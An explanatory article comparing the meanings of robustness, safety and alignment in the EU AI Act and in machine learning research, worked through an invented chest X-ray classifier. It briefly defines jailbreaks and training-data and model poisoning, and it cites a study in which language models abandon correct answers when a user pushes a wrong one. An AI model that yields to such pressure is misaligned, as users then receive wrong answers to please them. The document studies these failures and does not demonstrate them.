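# What robustness, safety and alignment mean in AI regulation and in machine learning research

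## Three words and the communities that use them

Robustness, safety and alignment are qualities people want in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Roughly, a robust system keeps working when conditions change, a safe one carries an acceptable risk of harm, and an aligned one does what people intend. Machine learning researchers, product-safety engineers and the officials who write AI law all use these words, but each group defines them differently. The differences matter mainly when one group is given another's test results as evidence.

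Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags likely pneumonia. The company tests it on images from a scanner that wasn't used for the training data, finds that it misses hardly any more cases than before, and writes "high robustness" in the product documentation. An EU regulator reads this as a claim that the product meets a legal duty to cope with the errors and faults of ordinary hospital use. The hospital's security engineer takes it to mean that nobody can fool the software by tampering with an image. An alignment researcher (someone who studies whether AI systems end up with the aims their makers had in mind) may take it to mean that the software learned to detect disease rather than some accidental feature of the training images. The test on one new scanner supports only a small part of the regulator's reading, shows nothing about tampering, and is at best a hint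 that the software learned to detect disease.

### How EU product law turns a word into a test

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and follows the pattern of older EU product law. The legislation sets essential requirements, which are results a product must achieve, and technical standards supply what the Commission's Joint Research Centre calls concrete approaches to meeting them. For robustness, the Act leaves nearly everything to the standards. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act sets general objectives for robustness but no metrics, parameters or pass marks.

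CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, draft the standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect. A provider (the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirement unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. According to the *Article 40* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, so a provider may ignore them and argue in its own way that its system complies.

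A committee's choice of metric therefore carries considerable legal weight. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* that the Act assumes, without saying so, that every requirement has some metric that measures it accurately, and that a provider can adjust a failing system until it passes without making it worse overall. They surveyed 74 research papers that measured an extra property, such as robustness or fairness, alongside ordinary performance. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the extra measurement, and in 48 they examined how the attempt affected other measurements. But 59 of the 74 papers don't recommend how developers should use such a measurement while building a system, which a company whose system failed a test would want to know.

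No harmonised standard for robustness has been published, so systems cannot yet be assessed against one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard, on quality management. The rest are still in development, after the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

### Why the legal meaning need not be the technical one

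Until the standards arrive, a provider has to work out what "robustness" means from the Act itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a related document, lists the common methods of legal interpretation: look at the ordinary meaning of the text, then at the surrounding text and related law, then at the purpose of the provision. The list has no separate step for how specialists use the word. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) state in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that they interpret the law autonomously, so a legal term takes its meaning from the law even where engineers use the same word for something else.

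Under this routine, "robustness" in the Act covers only things that go wrong without anyone intending it. The ordinary English word suggests sturdiness, which should include surviving attacks as well as accidents, but the Act narrows the meaning by covering deliberate tampering by outsiders under a separate cybersecurity duty. This division is compatible with the requirements' purpose of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, as long as some duty covers each kind of failure. Machine learning researchers use the word more broadly, counting resistance to attack as one of the standard kinds of robustness.

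It would be hard for a judge to know which of the researchers' definitions of "robustness" to borrow. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) report in *Beyond generalization* that none of three highly influential machine learning textbooks lists "robustness" in its index, and that researchers either use a narrow technical definition or leave the term undefined.

Technical usage still matters under the autonomous reading, which determines only which text prevails. Article 8 of the Act ties the requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art, and engineers help to draft the standards. Courts have not yet enforced the robustness duty, because it does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

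### Which rules apply to which thing

That duty applies only to *high-risk AI systems*. A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that other EU safety law covers, such as a medical device, a machine or a toy. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement.

The chest X-ray software falls under the product route. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI medical devices are automatically high-risk, except for a narrow group that makers may certify without an outside body, and diagnostic software is unlikely to qualify for that exception. During the 2026 revision of the Act, industry associations lobbied unsuccessfully to have medical devices regulated only through medical device law. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, confirms that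 the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to these devices. Those requirements take effect for AI in regulated products such as these in August 2028.

*General-purpose models* come under a different chapter. These models, such as large language models, can perform many tasks rather than just a single one they were trained for. Providers of the most capable ones have extra duties concerning systemic risk. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity.

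The Act also distinguishes a model from a system. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. In the X-ray product, the model is the part that turns an image into a score. The system also includes the link to the scanner, the code that crops and resizes the image, the threshold that turns a score into an alert, and the screen where a radiologist sees the alert. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk notes that an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as a system, since it usually has some kind of interface.

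This matters for evidence because the high-risk duties apply to systems, while researchers mostly test models. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as requiring providers to assess each component individually and then combine the results. That seems a sensible minimum, but components that pass individually can still fail when used together. For example, a model may handle images from a new scanner well, while the cropping code, written for the old scanner, cuts off the bottom of the lungs.

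American readers are more likely to know the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. The framework is voluntary, and following it does not give an organisation a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Safety and alignment in brief

In engineering, a product is safe when its remaining risk is judged acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3 Definitions* page). X-ray software that misses some pneumonias can therefore still be safe if the misses are rare and doctors catch most of them in time.

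Alignment is the match between what an AI system aims at or tends to do and what its developers, users or society intend. Researchers disagree about whether the system should match the instructions it receives, the intentions behind them, or some wider set of values. Suppose a radiologist tells an AI assistant to shorten a report. An assistant that matches only the instruction might drop a sentence about a small shadow on the lung. One that matches the intention keeps the sentence, because the radiologist plainly wanted the report to stay accurate. If a user asks for the cut in order to hide a missed diagnosis from the patient, an assistant that matches wider values refuses.

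Roth and colleagues divide the values version of the problem into a normative part, deciding which principles should count, and a technical part, working out how to encode them. Better engineering helps with the technical part but doesn't settle whose principles to choose.

### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi and colleagues propose two questions that make a claim of robustness precise enough to check. One of them, "Robustness of what?", identifies the aspect of performance that has to stay stable. Overall accuracy can be a poor choice. If five patients in a hundred have pneumonia, software that never flags anybody is right 95 percent of the time but finds no pneumonia, and its accuracy could stay stable on every scanner in the country. For a diagnostic tool, a more useful measure is usually recall, the share of real cases that the software finds, although a hospital that gets too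 many false alarms will also need to consider those.

"Robustness to what?" specifies the changes that the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues reject instructions like "robust to dissimilar inputs" as too vague to test. They also quote an international technical report on neural networks that describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no provider could demonstrate.

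Freiesleben and Grote define robustness more exactly, using four terms. The *target* is whatever should stay stable, and the *modifier* is whatever changes. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, *d*(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in the domain, where *d* measures the distance between two values of the target *T*, α is the tolerance, and do(*M* = *m*) means that someone sets the modifier *M* to *m* rather than merely observing that value. The definition covers what would happen under each change, whether or not anyone makes it.

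With invented figures, here is the company's claim about its X-ray software next to the claim that the security engineer thought it was making:

| | The company's test | The security engineer's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Share of pneumonia cases found | Share of pneumonia cases found |
| Modifier | The X-ray machine | The image, which an attacker alters |
| Domain | One new scanner model | Any alteration too slight for a radiologist to see |
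| Tolerance | A drop of two percentage points | A drop of two percentage points |

The company's column describes *distributional robustness*, which is how well a model keeps performing when data differ from its training data without anyone intending harm. Nolte and colleagues give the same kind of example, a new X-ray machine that can change the format or look of the images. The difference between the old and new data is called a *distribution shift*. The security engineer's column describes *adversarial robustness*, which is how well a model performs on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make it fail. Freiesleben and Grote cite a medical example from Finlayson and colleagues (2019), in which noise invisible to humans leads a model to classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence.

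Freiesleben and Grote argue that even kinds of robustness this different share more than a name, because a single definition fits all the usual kinds. They are right that the claims have the same form, but a good result in the left-hand column is not evidence for a claim in the right-hand column.

The tolerance is harder to set than it looks in the table. Freiesleben and Grote say that it depends on the application, and that software supporting clinical decisions should have a much tighter one than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. This doesn't settle whether two points is tight enough for pneumonia, and the Act contains no number either.

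The choice of domain can hide a worse problem. Freiesleben and Grote describe work by Zech and colleagues (2018) on a pneumonia model that performed well partly because it used confounding information, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Researchers call this a shortcut, and the alignment researcher hoped the company had ruled out this sort of problem. A test on a new scanner may expose the shortcut if the scanner is in a different hospital, where the marks may be missing and recall may fall sharply. If the new scanner is down the corridor from the old one and the same staff prepare the images in the same way, the software passes even though it still relies on the shortcut.

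## A medical image classifier tested as researchers test robustness

When machine learning researchers test robustness, they start from a *loss*, a number that is high when a prediction is bad. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over many images is the error rate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the ordinary goal of training as a low expected loss:

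E[ L(*x*, *y*; θ) ], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

Here *x* is an X-ray image as a list of pixel values, and *y* is the correct label (pneumonia or healthy). θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and L is the loss. *P* is the distribution the images come from, for example all chest X-rays taken on a hospital's old scanner, and E is the average over *P*. Researchers can't examine every image in the distribution, so they estimate the average on a test set.

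To measure adversarial robustness, they let an attacker alter each image before the model sees it. The result is the *adversarial risk*:

E[ max L(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ], with the maximum over every δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation δ is a set of small changes, one for each pixel. ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the limit on that size. The most common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any pixel. Computers usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to eight steps. Another measure, ℓ2, is the total change across the image, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks the worst perturbation separately for each image.

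Tsipras and colleagues add that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. A limit chosen for photographs of dogs may not suit X-rays, where a faint shadow can matter.

Distributional robustness uses the same formula for expected loss, but the images come from a different distribution *Q*, such as X-rays from a new scanner, and there is no attacker. A stricter version takes the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, for instance one for each hospital that might buy the software. If accuracy is 95 percent at four hospitals and 70 percent at a fifth, the average is 90 percent, but the worst-distribution score is 70 percent.

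A new scanner might brighten every pixel by twenty steps, far more than the attacker's limit of eight, but that change isn't chosen to exploit the model's weak points. The attacker picks smaller changes that do exploit them. A model can therefore cope with one kind of change and fail badly under the other.

### Training against an attacker

The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which seeks the parameters θ that minimise the adversarial risk. For each image in a training batch, the developer's program computes which small pixel changes would raise the loss fastest, makes those changes, trims any that exceed the limit, and repeats these steps several times. This search is called projected gradient descent. The program then adjusts θ to lower the loss on only the altered images, which keep their correct labels, and moves on to the next batch.

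The search slows training because the program must find new perturbations every time the parameters change. Tsipras and colleagues also mention that adversarial training may need more data.

A popular variant, TRADES, lets developers adjust the compromise between accuracy on clean images and robustness to attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty whenever the model's output on the altered image differs from its output on the clean one. A developer who cares more about attacks gives the penalty more weight. A model trained this way classified about 57 percent of images correctly under attack, while earlier defences had reached at most about 47 percent in the same setting.

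### What a certificate adds to a test

Figures like these depend on the attack used, and a stronger attack may lower them. *AutoAttack* is a standard set of four attacks. According to the review *Auto-ART* (2026), *AutoAttack*'s designers used it to re-test more than 50 defended models and often found that accuracy under attack was more than ten percentage points lower than the original papers had reported.

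*Certified robustness* replaces the attack with a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change the answer. One way to prove this follows a lemma in Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Suppose the X-ray model scores an image 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for healthy, a lead of 0.6 for pneumonia. Suppose also that the developer has proved that neither score can change by more than 30 times the size of the perturbation, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size *d* can then lower the pneumonia score and raise the healthy score by at most 30*d* each, which shrinks the lead by at most 60*d*. If *d* is below 0.01, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps, pneumonia still has the higher score.

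Proving the bound of 30 is the hard part. For a large network, the best provable bound may be much looser than the true one, which makes the certified size smaller. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes certificates as rigorous but often conservative. Another method, randomised smoothing, does not analyse the network's internals. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. A larger majority provably withstands a larger ℓ2 perturbation. The program can only sample the votes, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than with certainty.

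A certificate of this kind shows that the answer is stable, but that answer may be a wrong diagnosis. Yang and colleagues therefore call a classifier *robust* at an image if its answer stays the same throughout the permitted range, and *astute* if that answer is also correct. A certificate for tiny pixel changes also doesn't cover the new scanner, because the scanner's changes are usually larger than the certified size.

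### Two versions of the X-ray classifier

The following figures are invented. The company has trained version A in the ordinary way and version B with adversarial training. It scores both on 1,000 images, half showing pneumonia and half showing healthy lungs, so guessing would get 50 percent.

| Test (invented figures) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images from the old scanner | 94% | 88% |
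| The same images with random noise | 81% | 85% |
| Images from a new scanner | 90% | 82% |
| Worst perturbation of up to 4/255 per pixel | 3% | 64% |

Version A does better on clean images and on images from the new scanner, while version B does better under noise and attack. The company could truthfully call either version more robust, depending on which rows it reports. A hospital that sends images straight from its own scanners over a closed network would probably want A. An insurer that lets claimants upload their own X-rays has more reason to choose B, because claimants could tamper with the images.

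Many papers reduce such a table to one number, the drop in accuracy between the clean test and the harder one. Nolte and colleagues describe this as the typical measure, with a smaller drop counting as better robustness. A version C that flags every patient as having pneumonia would score 50 percent in all four rows, so its drop would be zero and it would rank as the most robust of the three. A more plausible model that scored 70 percent in every row would also rank above A and B.

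Zhang and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

*Natural error* is the share of clean images that the model gets wrong. *Boundary error* is the share that it gets right but that a permitted perturbation can push across the line between the two answers. The two errors add up to 6 + 91 = 97 percent for version A, 12 + 24 = 36 percent for version B, and 50 + 0 = 50 percent for version C. The drop in accuracy equals the boundary error, so a score based on the drop ignores natural error. Dividing accuracy on perturbed images by accuracy on clean images doesn't fix this, since version C then gets a perfect 1 despite getting half the clean images wrong.

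Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, suggest a better pair of measures. They first plot many ordinary models to see what accuracy on the shifted test usually accompanies a given accuracy on the clean test. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it lies above that trend:

ρ = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy that the trend predicts

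Their *relative robustness*, τ, is a model's accuracy on the shifted data with the defence minus its accuracy on the same data without the defence. Suppose that ordinary X-ray models with 88 percent accuracy on clean images typically get 80 percent on the new scanner. Version B gets 82 percent there, so its ρ is +2 points. Version A gets 90 percent, so B's τ is −8 points, and patients on the new scanner would be better off with A. Version C has a τ of −40 points. Taori and colleagues say that a useful defence should make both ρ and τ positive. A buyer doesn't need these measures if the company reports the clean accuracy and the accuracy on each harder test, rather than only the difference between them.

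### Whether one kind of robustness predicts another

Taori and colleagues ran the first very large check, testing 204 models on 213 versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Some versions had artificial changes such as blur, fog and adversarial perturbations, while others used new, unaltered photographs. The latter included ImageNetV2, a second test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues had built earlier to reproduce the original one. Models that resisted the artificial changes mostly did not do unusually well on the new photographs, which suggests that robustness is not a single quality. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial perturbations, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

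Video was an exception. Adversarially trained models had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of near-identical neighbouring frames, which makes sense because small changes between frames resemble small perturbations. But their relative robustness was negative on average, at −8.5 points for one common architecture, so the undefended models still got more frames right. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it cut the drop on the second test set from 8.6 points to 7.5.

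Those models are now old, and later results on the link between the two kinds of robustness are less bleak. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities. Adversarial training improved both resistance to attack and performance on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches and silhouettes, but lowered accuracy on clean images. Part of the gain on unfamiliar images may come from the scoring, which divides each robustness result by clean accuracy. If a model's clean accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent while its accuracy on sketches stays at 40 percent, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.57 even though it recognises no more sketches than before. They also found that a larger training set improved nearly every quality but made one family of models, Transformers, less resistant to attack.

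For medical images the closest evidence comes from Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They trained ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network on five small medical datasets, then tested them on clean images, on images with artificial corruptions such as blur and changed contrast, and under AutoAttack. On two of the datasets the ranking reversed much as it does in the invented table. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight:

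| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Under attack, the ordinary models classified almost no images correctly on any of the five datasets, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57 and 74 percent. Adversarial training also helped against corruption on every dataset except the chest X-rays, the one that matters to the X-ray company. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Mouton and colleagues didn't test images from other hospitals or scanners, which they name as a gap.

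The answer may depend on the size of the perturbations allowed in training. According to *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026), earlier studies found that adversarial training can harm distributional robustness, but there are counterexamples when the perturbations are small.

Even within one kind of robustness, a single score can mislead. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) reports that a frosted-glass effect cut the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image model, by 9.4 percent, while simulated frost cut another model's accuracy on pictures of food by only 3.3 percent. The effects of attacks vary too. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when measured by each model's worst result across all the attacks.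 Developers had trained the models against particular attacks, and this didn't protect them from the rest.

### The current state of the image benchmarks

The main leaderboard for adversarial robustness is RobustBench, which ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 RobustBench entries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best model classifies 93.6 percent of clean images correctly and 75.28 percent under attacks of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the best model scores 78.80 percent on clean images and 62.12 percent under attacks half that size. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the figures are 75.13 and 44.78 percent. The newest entry dates from 2024, so the leaderboard provides little information about image models from the past two years.

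Progress on CIFAR-10 may be limited by the test itself. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites work which found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered images no longer look like their original category even to people.

Their own study is a good example of why a result's label isn't enough to tell readers what was measured. They tested 36 image models under six groups of changes, all of which they call attacks. The groups include random colour changes, patterned masks laid over the picture, ordinary corruptions, and paintings or sculptures of the same objects. None of these involves a search for the model's weak points, and nobody made the paintings to fool a classifier. In the terms used here, much of what they measured is distributional robustness, which a security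 engineer would not expect from the title alone.

They counted how often a change from that broader mix turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Models with ten times as many parameters had a failure rate about 13 points lower, and models with ten times as much training data had one about 3 points lower. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Training on a specific change generalised only partly, as a network trained on masked images coped with new mask shapes but not with new colours. Six human volunteers stayed above 93 percent accuracy even with the heaviest masks.

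### Language models

Text has no pixels, so a limit such as 8/255 has no direct equivalent. Researchers instead specify which changes to characters, words or sentences are allowed, such as swapping words for synonyms. The attacker may also have a goal other than causing a factual error. A *jailbreak*, the language-model counterpart of an adversarial image, is an input written to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to the AI Act's cybersecurity duty than to its robustness duty.

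Increasing a model's size seems to improve its resistance to attacks less for language models than for image models. Zimmerli and colleagues cite research in which larger language models were not consistently harder to attack, although they were more accurate on ordinary tasks. At the time, extra computing power helped attackers more than defenders when model size was fixed.

*Wavering Oracles* (2026) tests something milder, whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back or suggests a wrong one. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answered 68.5 percent of questions correctly at first, but an explicit wrong suggestion overturned all of those correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick started with almost the same accuracy, 67.7 percent, and scored 58.1 percent on the paper's measure of accuracy under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95.3 percent at first and 81.7 percent under pressure.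 These models are small or date from 2025, so the results don't describe the best current systems, but they show that two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how easily a user can talk them out of a correct answer.

It is hard to say which kind of robustness the test measures. A user who suggests the wrong drug dose may be mistaken or may be trying to make the model fail. The text and the model's response are the same in both cases, and a benchmark score doesn't measure the user's intent.

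### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Defended models usually do worse on clean images. Bunzel compared the RobustBench models with undefended models of the same or a similar design and found an average accuracy loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and attack. On ImageNet, where he could match every design exactly, the average loss was 8.5 points. The best result in any category was a gain of 0.4 points. Researchers disagree about whether better methods could remove the loss.

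Tsipras and colleagues argue that it can be unavoidable, and they prove it for an artificial example. Each case has one strong clue that is right 95 percent of the time and many weak clues, each barely better than chance. In an X-ray, the strong clue might be a visible white patch and the weak clues 10,000 faint variations in texture. Suppose each weak clue is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for pneumonia and −0.03 for healthy lungs. The mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it lies on the correct side of zero more than 99 percent of the time. A classifier trained for high accuracy will therefore rely on that mean.

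Suppose an attacker can shift each number by 0.06. A pneumonia image whose weak clues averaged +0.03 now averages −0.03, and the classifier is wrong more than 99 percent of the time. A shift this small can't disguise the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue stays 95 percent accurate under attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that there is a trade-off between accuracy on clean cases and accuracy under attack. In this example, a classifier that is at least 99 percent accurate on clean cases can be at most 19 percent accurate under attack. More data doesn't help, because the trade-off comes from how the clues relate to the diagnosis.

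Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different example. In it, all possible images lie along a line, with healthy and diseased cases alternating in stripes only as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. Under attack, a perfectly accurate classifier gets every image wrong, while one that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent right.

An early objection to the first example was that it doesn't involve real adversarial images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) points to cases in which the strong clue happens to be wrong. Once the attacker has also reversed the weak clues, all the evidence favours the other diagnosis, and the classifier is arguably right to change its answer.

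Yang and colleagues accept that such examples are possible but deny that real image collections look like them. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. Apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images, the other three datasets were also well separated. If images of different classes are always more than twice the attack size apart, a classifier that gives each altered image the label of the nearest class will be both accurate and robust. They conclude that the loss comes from current training methods, which don't make the model's scores change gradually enough or don't carry over well to new images.

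The measurements are convincing, but they show only that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Separation is easy to achieve, because two chest X-rays of different people will differ by a wide margin in at least one pixel whatever their diagnoses. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the classifier from a limited number of examples, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to train one.

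Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to limited data. They argue that an accurate and robust classifier must be possible because human vision already copes with imperceptible changes. They show mathematically that adding altered but correctly labelled examples can still make a simple model worse on ordinary ones, because fitting the altered examples can make its predictions less accurate elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 the accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as they added data. Their remedy is *robust self-training*, in which an ordinary model labels a large pool of extra images and the robust model learns from those too. In their simple mathematical setting this removes the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images compared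 with plain adversarial training.

Tsipras and colleagues answer the argument from human vision by noting that people do worse than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile patterns that people don't notice. A robust model would have to give those patterns up. They also found the opposite effect from more training images. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when data were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but began to reduce it as the training set grew.

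The dispute is still unresolved. Theorists continue to find settings where the loss is real, such as the one in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), where it persists even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) includes another explanation, from Preetum Nakkiran, that robust classifiers have to be more complex and the models in use are too simple. Raghunathan and colleagues had doubted this, since large networks are flexible enough to memorise random labels. In practice, the gap has narrowed but not closed. In Bunzel's figures for ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of defended models rose from about 63 percent for those published in 2019 to 77 percent for those published in 2024, when the best undefended model had 91 percent.

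The two sides are partly answering different questions. Some problems force a choice between accuracy and robustness, and the standard photograph collections probably don't. Whether chest X-rays force this choice depends on how much of the useful information is in fragile patterns, and Mouton and colleagues tested this directly. They altered each training image very slightly, so that a trained model classified it as a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. Only the fragile patterns matched the labels. A new model trained on this set still reached 81.62 percent balanced accuracy on unaltered chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50.

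So fragile patterns carry a lot of information about pneumonia, at least in small images from a single collection, and a defence that suppresses them is likely to make the classifier somewhat less accurate. These patterns might be faint signs of disease that radiologists overlook, or they might be shortcuts, like the hooks at the image edges in the study by Zech and colleagues. Testing on images from the same collection can't show which.

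## Article 15 of the EU AI Act: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties

From August 2028 the company that sells the chest X-ray software must comply with Article 15 of the AI Act, and it will want to use its test results as evidence. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are separate duties under the article, and a high-risk system has to meet all three. People sometimes mistakenly summarise the article as saying that robustness means accuracy, resilience and cybersecurity.

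In the invented results for versions A and B of the classifier, the scores on clean images are evidence about accuracy, those on noisy images and on the new scanner about robustness, and those under attack about cybersecurity. A researcher would report version B's 64 percent under attack as a robustness result, but it doesn't help the company meet the Act's robustness duty.

### The five paragraphs

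Paragraph 1 sets the general rule that high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*). The Act doesn't define any of the three terms. Recital 74 adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose (the use the provider specifies) and the generally acknowledged state of the art (official text, Council of the EU). For example, X-ray software that screens patients overnight with no doctor present probably has to miss fewer pneumonias than software that gives a radiologist a second opinion.

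Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with bodies such as metrology institutes. The paragraph names accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity. This is a little odd, since researchers have put a great deal of work into measuring accuracy under attack, which belongs to the cybersecurity duty.

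Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The X-ray company might state that its software finds 92 percent of pneumonias and wrongly flags 6 percent of healthy patients. The paragraph mentions only accuracy, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that Article 13 also requires providers to tell their customers what levels of robustness and cybersecurity to expect.

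Paragraph 4 sets out the robustness duty. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. The paragraph calls for technical and organisational measures, so staff training or a maintenance schedule can count as well as code. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs (*feedback loops*).

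Paragraph 5 is the cybersecurity duty. Systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers need measures against the following:

- *data poisoning*, which is tampering with the training data
- *model poisoning*, which is tampering with pre-trained components that the developer builds on
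- *adversarial examples*, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake
- confidentiality attacks, which extract private information
- "model flaws", which the Act doesn't explain

Article 15 uses the word "resilient" for both robustness (paragraph 4) and cybersecurity (paragraph 5), again without defining it. The two duties differ in the cause of the failure they cover. For example, software might miss a pneumonia because part of an X-ray is too dark. The failure falls under paragraph 4 if dust on the detector darkened the image and under paragraph 5 if an attacker did, even if the image and the mistake are the same.

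### Five failures of the X-ray system

| What goes wrong | Paragraph | Nearest idea in machine learning research |
|---|---|---|
| A worn detector adds grain to the images | 4 | Distributional robustness |
| The hospital replaces its scanner | 4, most likely | Distributional robustness |
| An intruder changes labels in the training data | 5 | Resistance to data poisoning |
| Someone alters an image so that the software misses a pneumonia | 5 | Adversarial robustness |
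| The server that runs the software crashes | 4 | None in tests of models |

The new scanner is the least certain entry. Nothing is broken, so it isn't an error or a fault, and "inconsistencies" covers it only if the word is read broadly enough to include a difference between the training images and the new ones. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* page supports the broader reading, because the recital covers undesirable behaviour that results from limitations within the system or its environment, and its examples include "unexpected situations". Software trained on images from only one scanner has such a limitation. If paragraph 4 didn't cover it, the robustness duty would miss one of the most common ways medical classifiers fail. The company can reduce its legal risk by stating in the instructions which scanners it has tested, since performance under the Act is assessed against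 the intended purpose.

Some of the other entries change if the cause changes. If a tired annotator mislabels the same images as the intruder did, the model is faulty in the same way, but there was no attack, so the failure belongs under paragraph 4 and the Act's separate rules on data quality. A server crash moves from paragraph 4 to paragraph 5 if ransomware caused it. The company often won't know the cause when a failure first appears, so it makes sense to test and plan for the failure itself and cite the evidence under both paragraphs.

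### How far the legal duties match the research terms

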